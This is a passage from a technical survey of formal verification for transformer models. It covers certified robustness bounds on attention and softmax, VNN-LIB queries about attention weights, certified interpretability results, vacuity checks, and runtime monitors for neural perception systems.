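The certified radius shrinks quickly as layers are added, while the distance to the nearest harmful word stays about the same. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than less robust models. The true safe radius could still be well below that distance, since a point between two words might also change the label. Plain interval arithmetic did far worse, certifying a radius of 0.0000000007 on the three-layer Yelp model.

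The certified radii carry some information about the model. Words with a small radius should matter more to the prediction, and Shi and colleagues checked this against SST's labels for how positive or negative each word is. The words their method ranked least important were almost perfectly neutral, averaging 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. The words ranked least important using the model's gradients averaged 0.40.

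Layer normalisation in standard transformers usually divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which is another division by a quantity that varies with the input. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their models to get tighter bounds, and report that accuracy stayed comparable. Several later groups also removed it. A proof about such a model doesn't carry over to a transformer that keeps the division.

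### Zonotopes with the sum constraint

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that extends zonotopes to represent sets of inputs within a given Euclidean distance. DeepT also enforces the rule that attention weights sum to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2020 method does not enforce this rule.

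Zonotopes suit this constraint well. In the three-weight example, the verifier can write each weight as 0.4 + 0.2·e, with a separate factor e between -1 and 1. The weights sum to 1 exactly when

    e1 + e2 + e3 = -1

Solving this equation for e1 and substituting gives the output as 4.4 + 0.4·e2 + 0.8·e3, which is at least 3.2. Solving for e3 instead gives the exact upper bound of 4.8. Because neurons share factors, the equation can also tighten bounds on other neurons.

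Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also proved robustness when every word in a long sentence may be replaced by any of its synonyms, where checking each combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. However, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepT as faster than the method of Shi and colleagues but no better at proving properties. The two claims may refer to different versions of that method, since Shi and colleagues tested both a combined version and a slower, fully backward one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the sum constraint, so it's unclear how much of DeepT's gain comes from it.

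### Flattening softmax only once

The first attention weight can be written as

    a1 = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 - s1) + ... + exp(sn - s1))

The earlier methods replace each exponential with a line and then the reciprocal with another line, so the second error adds to the first. In tests on artificial data, Wei and colleagues found that for small weights the resulting upper bound could be at least ten times as loose as a constant bound equal to the largest value the weight can take.

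They instead derive curved bounds, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, so any plane tangent to either is also a valid bound. The verifier can then bound the whole softmax with these curves and replace each with a tangent plane only once, at the midpoint of the score ranges.

They tested this on three handwritten-digit classifiers with attention layers, using 500 images for each. The table shows the share of images for which the verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 5/256 leaves the label unchanged.

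| Network | Accuracy | Proved with the older bounds | Proved with the best new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| Large | 99% | 13.0% | 41.2% |

The new softmax bounds made much less difference on a transformer for film reviews. The proved share rose from 26.4% to 28.2% for the largest change to the embeddings and didn't rise at all for the smallest. This may be because softmax wasn't the main source of error in that model. Wei and colleagues left better bounds on the products to future work.

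### Choosing a mixture of planes

Two papers from 2026 improve the bounds on products. The table for s1·s2 above shows the idea, since the average of the two lower planes gave -4 where either plane alone gave -8. If L1 and L2 are the two lower planes, every mixture

    (1 - α)·L1 + α·L2,   with α between 0 and 1

is also a valid lower bound, and the same works for the upper planes.

Huang and colleagues observe that every mixture has the same average gap over the box, so this average can't be used to choose α. The best mixture depends on the property being verified, because the bound must be tight near the input that comes closest to violating that property. The verifier therefore adjusts each α by gradient descent to improve the final bound. As with the multipliers in Beta-CROWN, a poor search weakens the bound but never produces a false proof.

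Huang and colleagues used the same two review datasets and the same size of model as Shi and colleagues. For a change to one word, the average certified radius grew by between 0.3% and 10%, depending on the model and the distance measure. On the three-layer Yelp model, it rose from 0.130 to 0.142 in Euclidean distance. On the one-layer SST model, the older method did about as well. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the older method. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on the product, but these mostly did worse than the mixtures.

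Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same mixtures by another route. At each point, the better of two lower planes is the higher one, and ReLU can express this choice:

    max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 - L1)

This bound is tighter than either plane but not linear. Verifiers can already relax a ReLU, and replacing ReLU(t) with the line α·t below it gives exactly the mixture above. Existing methods for choosing this slope in ordinary ReLU networks therefore also work for attention.

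Their tool, BuFFeT, has a fast version, which picks one of the two planes by a simple rule, and a slow version, which optimises α. They tested both on ten models with 140 tasks each. Each task was again to find the largest safe change to one word. Eight of the models had one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers.

| | Fast version | Slow version |
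|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in radius, six-layer models | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Running time compared with the 2020 method | 1.1 to 1.7 times | 33.5 to 96.9 times |

On the six-layer SST model, the slow version took an average of 974 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the 2020 method. For TinyBERT, the radius was up to about 2.7 times as large. The advantage was small on one-layer models and grew with depth, as one would expect if every layer adds its own error. The fast version sometimes did worse than the 2020 method, and the slow version did so in one of the 1,400 tasks.

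The gains of 3.6 times and 10% aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the best single task and the second is an average. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare their tool with Huang and colleagues' method. The radii in different papers aren't comparable either, because each group trained its own models. When Huang and colleagues ran the 2020 method on their own three-layer Yelp model, it certified an average radius of 0.130, while Shi and colleagues had reported 0.072 for theirs.

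### How much do the score ranges reveal?

All these methods compute a range for each attention score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound on the output that these ranges allow when the values are fixed.

If all scores but one stay fixed, the output moves in only one direction as the remaining score increases. The output therefore reaches its minimum at some combination where every score is at one end of its range. With n tokens there are 2^n such combinations, but the verifier only needs to check n + 1 of them. A weighted average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by value and try each possible dividing line between the two groups.

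Suppose three scores each range from 0 to ln 2, so their exponentials range from 1 to 2, and the values are again 2, 4 and 6.

| Tokens with the highest possible score | Exponentials | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| The first | 2, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| The first two | 2, 2, 1 | 3.6 |
| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

The exact minimum is 3.5. Each weight ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, and these ranges alone give a lower bound of 2.4. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises the bound to 3.4, which removes most of the error. This constraint still allows the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which softmax can't produce from these scores because the first weight reaches 0.5 only when both other scores are at their lowest, and then the other two weights are 0.25 each.

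The exact method raised the proved share of correctly classified images from 46.5% to 92.5% in a test on telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 49 patches per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, 16 patches and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On a complete transformer block for pictures of clothing, it rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, for a model that classified 70.8% of the images correctly.

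Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the score ranges and fixed lower bounds on the values. Further improvement requires other information, for example that two scores are never high at the same time, or that a token's value falls whenever its score rises. The verifier also bounds each row of weights separately, so it may combine the worst case for one row with the worst case for another even when no single input causes both.

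*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps some of this information. It writes all softmax outputs as polynomials in the same symbols, so a bound on the difference between two outputs covers only the combinations of values that the shared symbols allow. The paper states that softmax had no earlier sound treatment of this kind, which seems to overlook DeepT.

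### Replacing softmax

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to change the model. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studies transformers that use sparsemax in place of softmax. Sparsemax weights are also nonnegative and sum to 1, but the function is piecewise linear and can set a weight to exactly 0. For the scores 0 and ln 3 from the first section, sparsemax gives the weights 0 and 1, while softmax gives 0.25 and 0.75.

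A solver can represent sparsemax exactly with on/off variables, as it does for ReLU. Attention also multiplies variables together, so Liao and colleagues use a solver that accepts quadratic constraints. To help the solver, they first bound each attention weight. The lower bound uses the weight's own lowest score and the others' highest scores, and the upper bound uses its highest score and the others' lowest. The resulting ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1.

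They applied the method to a system that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. The transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size, but tended to be less robust. Loose bounds might explain such a difference in robustness with the methods above, but not here, because this method finds the exact limit of robustness. However, the result may not hold for transformers with softmax, and exact solving is practical only for small models.

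### How large are the verified models?

Judging by their stated layer sizes, the six-layer models that Liu and colleagues tested have roughly 9.4 million weights in their attention and feed-forward layers, and TinyBERT has about 4.6 million. The largest models tested by Shi and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues have about 1.6 million. Liu and colleagues' models appear to be among the largest transformers with published proofs of this kind, but current language models have billions of weights.

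Model size alone is a poor measure of progress because the set of allowed inputs matters just as much. The tests on reviews usually change only one word, while the tests that let many pixels of an image change at once use much smaller models. Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify on a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, and the largest clothing classifier in the Vertex-Softmax tests has only about 8,000 weights in its transformer block.

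Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, in the one-word tests, a ball around a word's embedding may contain few or no other words that make sense. A larger radius then shows that the bounds are tighter, but it may not rule out any sentence that someone could type. DeepT's result on synonyms is closer to a practical guarantee, since it covers substitutions that people can make.

Most of this work also concerns encoders, which read a whole text at once. Today's chatbots instead use decoder-only transformers, in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verification method for decoder-only transformers. It builds on the observation that a one-layer decoder is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a stored state.

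Research on full-size language models has mostly turned to other kinds of guarantee. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list filters proven to resist certain attacks on prompts, statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a given distribution, and monitors that enforce rules while the model runs. None of these covers the worst case for the transformer's own computation, as a proof about its attention layers would have to.

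## What can be stated and proved about attention itself?

In the tests on reviews and images, attention was an obstacle between the input and the label. It can also be the subject of a property. Suppose a small classifier reads five tokens through one attention head, and its ONNX file stores the head's scores and weights as named tensors. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare both:

    (declare-network f
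      (declare-input  X real [1,5,16])
      (declare-hidden S real [1,1,5,5] "scores")
      (declare-hidden A real [1,1,5,5] "weights")
      (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

The indices of S and A stand for the batch, the head, the position that attends and the token it attends to, all counted from 0. A[0,0,4,1] is therefore the weight that the last position gives to the second token. After the limits on the input, the query needs one more line, which describes a violation of the claim:

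| Claim | Violation |
|---|---|
| The last position gives the second token a weight of at least 0.8 | `(assert (< A[0,0,4,1] 0.8))` |
| The last position gives the second token more weight than the fourth | `(assert (<= A[0,0,4,1] A[0,0,4,3]))` |
| The third position gives no weight to the fourth token, which a mask hides | `(assert (> A[0,0,2,3] 0.0))` |

All three lines are linear because the network computes softmax and the query only reads the result.

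The second claim can use the scores S in place of the weights A, because softmax divides every exponential in a row by the same total and so keeps the weights in that row in the same order as their scores. The solver still has to bound the products inside the scores, but it can skip softmax.

The third claim depends on how the model applies its mask. An exponential is never 0, so a weight is exactly 0 only if the mask removes the token completely. In ONNX's *Attention* operator specification, a true/false mask does this by adding minus infinity to the score. A mask can also be numeric, and some models use a large negative number such as -10,000. The weight is then tiny but nonzero in exact arithmetic, while float32 rounds it to 0. The query would be satisfiable with type `real` and unsatisfiable with float32, so it's safer to claim that the weight stays below 0.000001.

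### How far ahead must a score be?

An author can also translate a minimum weight into conditions on the scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(s_i) gives the weight of token i as

    a_i = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(s_j - s_i) over all other tokens j)

So a_i is at least c exactly when that sum is at most (1-c)/c. This condition is not linear, but some linear conditions imply it and others follow from it.

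Suppose s_i leads every other score by at least m. With n tokens, the sum has n - 1 terms, each at most exp(-m). It is small enough if (n-1)·exp(-m) ≤ (1-c)/c, which means

    sufficient:  s_i - s_j ≥ ln((n-1)·c/(1-c))   for every other j

Conversely, no single term may exceed (1-c)/c, since the other terms are positive:

    necessary:   s_i - s_j ≥ ln(c/(1-c))         for every other j

With five tokens and c = 0.8, the sufficient lead is ln 16, about 2.77, and the necessary lead is ln 4, about 1.39. Between the two, the result depends on all the scores together:

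| Leads over the four other tokens | Weight | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.80 | yes |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.65 | no |
| 1.5, 10, 10, 10 | 0.82 | yes |
| 1.3, 10, 10, 10 | 0.79 | no |

As with approximate preimages, a claim needs the stricter condition and an assumption needs the looser one. To prove the claim "the weight is at least 0.8", proving a lead of 2.773 over every other token is enough (rounded up to be safe). If the solver finds an input with a smaller lead, the weight may still be large enough, which has to be checked by running the network on that input. If the large weight is an assumption, the condition should require a lead of only 1.386, rounded down.

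The gap between the two leads is ln(n-1), which is 1.39 for five tokens and 6.93 for 1,024. Score bounds also have to be fairly tight for this to work. In the example from the previous section, with 64 entries per query and key, the planes give a lower bound on a score that is 2 too low, which would use up most of a lead of 2.77.

### Are the weights in the file?

If an ONNX file represents attention as a multiplication, a softmax and another multiplication, the attention weights are the softmax output, a tensor that can be named in a query. But a file can also use a single Attention operator that takes the queries, keys and values and returns the output. The attention weights then exist only inside the operator, so `declare-hidden` cannot refer to them.

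The operator does have an optional fourth output for this purpose. A setting determines what it contains:

| Setting | Fourth output |
|---|---|
| 0 (default) | Scores before any cap or mask |
| 1 | Scores after an optional cap on their size |
| 2 | Scores after the cap and the mask |
| 3 | Attention weights |

A condition on minimum weight needs setting 3, and the score conditions above need setting 2. With setting 0 or 1, a token that the mask hides could have the highest score and still get no weight. The cap shrinks large leads, so a lead of 2.77 under setting 0 may not be enough. The operator returns only one of the four outputs, so it can't supply both S and A for the query above. According to developer notes for ONNX Runtime on SkillsMP, settings 1 and 2 have also been swapped, so the author has to know which version of the specification a tool follows.

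Under the specification, the operator returns a row of zeros when a mask hides every token from a position. The weights in that row add up to 0, so a solver that requires every row to add up to 1 would exclude inputs that the network accepts.

If the file doesn't use the fourth output, someone has to add it. This doesn't change the math, but it can change which code runs. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, works through the tokens in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. According to a description on SemanticDiff, a site that displays code changes, ONNX Runtime's code for Nvidia chips uses FlashAttention only if no scores are requested, among other conditions. SemanticDiff's *[SDPA] Update SDPA API and make function Public* shows that PyTorch's developers removed the option to return weights from the fast attention function altogether, and PyTorch's documentation says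 that its standard attention module uses this function when possible.

The two routes should give the same output but haven't always. SemanticDiff's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* records a bug in the Transformers library that caused incorrect masking when a user requested a Llama model's attention weights. The developers fixed it and added tests that compare the two routes. *TorchLean* (2026) defines both ordinary attention and FlashAttention in the proof assistant Lean, which might eventually make it possible to prove that the two agree instead of testing it.

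### Conditions on heads in BERT and GPT-2

The closest published work to the three examples is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm the parts of a trained network carry out, usually by looking at one input at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use their own tool to check whether an observation about an attention head still holds when every entry of every token's embedding may change by up to ε. The conditions they check are that the same tokens keep the highest weights, that chosen tokens together keep at least a given weight, and that the entropy of a row of attention weights stays within certain limits.

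The tool uses a kind of zonotope that can represent products exactly. For the product s1·s2 in the previous section, it would work with x1² - x2² and find the true minimum of -1, whereas the best mixture of planes gave -4. It represents the scores exactly only if no layer normalisation comes before them. GPT-2 normalises first, so the tool adds an error term there.

The table shows how often the tool certified that the top token stays on top. The last column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on the share in which the top token does stay on top.

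| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Only the first-layer result is strictly a proof. For later layers, the tool approximates the earlier part of the network by a linear function, estimates the error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sampled estimate can miss the worst case, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound. They also derive a provable bound on this error, and on a small test model that bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. A search over 450 combinations of input and ε found no false certificate.

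The allowed changes, with ε from 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certificates don't cover any other sentence. The minimum weights were also modest. For a single token, the threshold was 0.2, or 1.6 times an equal share, which implies eight tokens. By the formulas above, a lead of 0.56 is enough to guarantee that weight, and a token can reach it while trailing another by up to 1.39.

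The results can still distinguish between heads. Kevin Wang and co-authors identified heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The Munich group tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, it certified head 10 on all 60 sentences and head 1 on only one. Even without any changes, head 10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 sentences and head 1 on only 36, so the group's claim that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal this difference seems too strong.

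For comparison, this work also reports results from the bound-propagation method CROWN on the top-token condition in GPT-2 small. CROWN certified 43.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second. These are the closest results to a standard solver's on a condition on attention. There appears to be no published run in which a solver reads such a condition from a VNN-LIB file.

### From an attention pattern to a guaranteed accuracy

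A proof about attention is more useful if it leads to a conclusion about the output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 very small transformers. Each has one layer, one head and no feed-forward network, and its task is to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

The models solve the task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.24 on average. The largest number gets an attention weight of about 0.53 when the other three are each one smaller, and about 0.80 when they are each two smaller.

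Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Splits the model into its paths and checks each one exhaustively | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also uses the explanation of how the paths work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

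The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first because it considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst order. It loses fewer than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation is incomplete. One simple pattern in the scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, but what remains looks like noise. A proof that doesn't describe the noise has to assume that it always combines in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to short proofs, and it would probably get worse with more layers.

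*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to test explanations, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

### Circuits that survive replacement

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by replacing all activations outside it with constants, such as zeros or averages, and comparing the output with the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this test with a proof. They offer two guarantees:

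- With the outside activations fixed at constants, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in a region.
- For a fixed input x, the circuit's output stays within δ of the original when the outside activations take any values that some input z in a region produces.

The check for the second guarantee joins two copies of the network. The full copy runs on z, while the circuit runs on x and takes the activations outside it from the full copy. The solver, α,β-CROWN, looks for a z that changes the output by more than δ. The replaced values all come from one real input, so the query avoids the impossible combinations of values that cause problems when a network is cut. In VNN-LIB 2.0, `declare-hidden` can't replace a hidden value, so the joined model has to include the replacement.

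To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. The table compares this with a version that tests only sampled inputs, for the first guarantee:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Average size, sampled → proved | Average time, sampled → proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 filters | 0.23 s → 50 min |
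| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 neurons | 0.31 s → 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 filters | 0.11 s → 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 filters | 0.01 s → 3 min |

All the proved circuits hold on the whole region by construction and are only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues allow a circuit to consist of attention heads, but they tested only vision networks, at the level of neurons and filters. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a solver could handle softmax and products in two joined copies.

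*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the circuit a method finds stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it.

### Proofs about programs instead of weights

All the proofs so far cover inputs of a fixed length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about texts of any length, but about short programs instead of trained networks. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language whose basic operation counts how many positions up to the current one meet a condition. An attention head does something similar when it spreads its weight equally over those positions.

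A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts opening and closing brackets. It accepts a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use an existing checker, Kind2, to find out whether two programs accept the same texts. If they don't, Kind2 returns a text on which they differ. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every case.

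They used the checker to look for simpler programs equivalent to a given one. The search succeeded within five minutes for 15 of the 18 benchmark languages in their main results, and checking took 10 to 91 seconds for each. The bracket example shows why the proof is useful, since a program learned from examples alone was right on only 99.5% of the test texts.

The programs come from examples or other programs, and none is extracted from a trained transformer. A proof about a program applies to a network only if someone also proves that the program and the network agree.

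Some theorems also hold for any weights. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) determines exactly how many heads a one-layer, attention-only transformer needs to represent any function that depends only on how many of its yes/no inputs are "yes". Lean checked the proofs. Such a theorem can show that a model has too few heads to compute a certain function, but not what a particular trained head does.

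### Does a weight explain the output?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. They disputed the common reading of a high weight as a sign that the token mattered for the answer. For example, if three tokens have the values 2, 4 and 6, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 4, and so do 0.5, 0 and 0.5, even though the middle token no longer has any weight.

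Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights aren't chosen freely, because they are learned together with the rest of the model. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

A solver could test the first reply for a particular model by checking whether any allowed input gives the token a weight below 0.1 and still gets the same label. If there is none, the alternative weights exist in theory, but the model never uses them for that label in that region. This result would still show only which weights and labels occur together. Finding out whether the output depends on the weight requires changing the weight and keeping the rest fixed, as circuit research does.

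The second reply is reasonable, but it also limits what a proof can show. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six components in which one component alone computes the output, and a different pair of components also computes it. Neither circuit has a part that could be left out. A proof that a circuit is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the only sufficient one, and the same is true of an attention pattern.

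A proof that an attention weight stays above 0.8 shows how much of one position's value vector goes into a head's average. With bounds on the values, it also limits the head's output. If one coordinate of the value vector is 6 at that position and at least 2 at all others, the output in that coordinate is at least 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. But other heads also contribute to the layer's output, and a transformer normally adds each position's own vector back after attention. In later layers, the vector at a position already contains information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.8 on a position can't be read as a weight of 0.8 on the word there.

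Stable attention does not guarantee a stable prediction. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use random noise and a denoising model to certify that the most attended parts of an image stay mostly the same when the image changes slightly. They require a separate guarantee for the prediction, because the attention values can stay in the same order while their sizes change enough to alter the prediction.

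The Munich group found a case where the more stable head was less useful. They trained a transformer with two heads and 1,218 parameters to detect a repeated token. At ε = 0.02, one head's top token was provably stable in 97% of cases and the other's in 72%. Removing either head left accuracy on unchanged inputs at 100%. Under attack with ε = 0.05, accuracy stayed at 100% without the more stable head but fell to 90% without the other, whose attention moved to follow the repeated token.

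## What does such a proof establish about the deployed model?

An unsatisfiable query proves a statement about one model file and a stated set of inputs, usually in exact arithmetic. The deployed system may run a later version of that file, and its hardware rounds numbers. If the property assumes something about hidden-layer activations, the proof doesn't cover inputs that violate that assumption.

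### Can the assumption ever be true?

An assumption that no input meets, such as z1 ≥ 3 in the two-neuron example, makes every claim provable. Chip verifiers call this problem vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) illustrates it with the rule that an acknowledgment must follow every request. A system that never makes a request satisfies the rule. The paper quotes researchers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new chip design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

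Under the standard definition of vacuity, part of a property is irrelevant if replacing it with any other statement leaves the result unchanged. In "if z1 ≥ 3 then y ≥ 0", the most demanding replacement for y ≥ 0 is "false", so the test is to delete the line y < 0 from the query. The remaining query is satisfiable only if some allowed input has z1 ≥ 3. If it is unsatisfiable, the proof covers no inputs.

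A milder problem is an unnecessary assumption, which can be found by replacing the assumption with "true" and checking whether the property still holds. For example, "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ -3" doesn't need its assumption, because y never falls below -2. Dropping the assumption would give a stronger result.

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers, the tools that verify chip designs. A neural network verifier could run one after each successful proof by making an extra query.

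A satisfiable answer shows only that at least one input meets the assumption. The condition z1 ≥ 1.9 is satisfiable, but only 0.125% of the input box meets it, compared with 12.5% for z1 ≥ 1. It is therefore also useful to run the network on realistic data and count the inputs that meet the condition. For the CIFAR-10 proofs with activation patterns, this would show whether they cover any of the seven images they started from.

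### The same function with different hidden values

The property "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ 0" fails for the version of the two-neuron network that doubles z1 and then halves it, because the new z1 reaches 1 when x1 + x2 reaches 0.5. To restore the original property, its author has to change the assumption to z1 ≥ 2.

Anyone can rescale a hidden ReLU neuron in this way by any positive factor, so each network has endless equivalents with different hidden values. Some conditions survive rescaling better than others:

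| Condition | Change to the network | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The first neuron is on | z1 doubles | None |
| z1 ≥ 1 | z1 doubles | Must become z1 ≥ 2 |
| z1 ≥ z2 | z1 doubles | Must become z1 ≥ 2·z2 |
| An attention weight is at least 0.8 | Queries double and keys halve | None |

The attention weight stays the same because each score is a product of a query and a key, so the two changes cancel. A condition on the queries themselves would no longer hold. Reordering the neurons in a layer, or the heads in an attention layer, also leaves the output unchanged if the weights that follow are reordered to match, but it breaks any condition that refers to a neuron or head by its position.

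Rescaling can be unintentional. Software that prepares a network for fast execution may fold a multiplication into the weights of the layer before it. If the tensor keeps its name and shape, the old query still passes the type checker even though the tensor's values have changed.

### What has to be proved again?

| Change to the model | Risk for the old query | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tensor names change | The name is missing, or now belongs to another tensor | Correct the name and keep the proof |
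| An optimiser merges operations | The tensor is missing or holds a different quantity | Find the matching tensor, adjust the condition and run the query again |
| Someone retrains the network | The query still runs, but the features may have a new meaning | Run it again and test the condition on labelled data |
| Someone quantises the network | Hidden values and outputs shift slightly | Run it again, or prove a limit on the shift |

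Renaming is harmless only if someone confirms that nothing else changed. Storing a checksum of the model file with each proof is a practical safeguard, since the query doesn't identify a file. Roy and colleagues also stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out.

Retraining the network can affect the assumption as well as the solver's result. If the assumption comes from a classifier that takes hidden features as input, as in the driving study by Cheng and colleagues, retraining may change those features, and the classifier may start to miss bends it used to detect. Someone then has to measure the classifier's miss rate again, and probably retrain it too.

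When the change is small, part of the old proof may still be useful. Suppose a query with both versions of the two-neuron network proves that z1 and y each differ by at most δ between them, for every allowed input. If the new z1 is at least 1, the old z1 is at least 1 - δ. In the old network this implies y ≥ -2δ, so in the new network

    z1 ≥ 1   implies   y ≥ -3δ

With δ = 0.01, the guarantee weakens from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ -0.03. Someone who expects to quantise a model can leave a margin for this by proving a stricter claim about the original model under a looser assumption. The margin is less likely to help after retraining, which can change hidden values a great deal.

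### Checking the assumption while the system runs

The proof for the Audi driving network needs a runtime monitor because Cheng and colleagues built the proof's set of feature vectors from training images. Together, the proof and the monitor guarantee that, for every image the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend, either the network doesn't suggest steering far left or the monitor raises an alarm.

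The simplest kind is a box monitor, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe how to build in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. For each neuron in a chosen layer, the engineer records the lowest and highest values on the training data and widens this range by a small buffer. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value leaves its range.

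Suppose the training inputs of the two-neuron network all have x2 = 0 and x1 between 0 and 1. Then z1 and z2 are always equal, and y is always 0. Without a buffer, the box allows each hidden value to lie between 0 and 1. The input (0.5, -0.5) has the hidden vector (0, 1), which is inside the box, but its output is -1. The best lower bound anyone can prove with this monitor is therefore y ≥ -1.

A monitor on the difference z1 - z2 works much better. The difference is always 0 in the training data, so with a buffer of 0.1 every accepted input has y ≥ -0.1. The proof is trivial here because the difference is this tiny network's output. For the Audi network, comparing only neighbouring neurons takes 99 differences for a layer of 100 neurons.

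Comparing every pair of neurons takes far longer. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) tested whether such monitors, called octagons, could detect handwritten digits that the network had never been trained to recognise. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more of the unfamiliar digits and gave fewer false alarms. This is good evidence for boxes as detectors, but the test didn't measure how much a tighter set helps a solver.

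Henzinger and colleagues also group each class's training vectors into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. This leaves out the empty space between clusters. A proof then needs a separate query for each box, or one query that joins the boxes with "or".

### Alarms from on/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) monitor which neurons are on instead of their exact values. For each class, they store the on/off patterns of all correctly classified training images. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a chosen number of neurons.

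They tested this on a digit network with 40 neurons in the monitored layer and an error rate of 1.19%. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Differing neurons allowed | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real errors | Share of all errors that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

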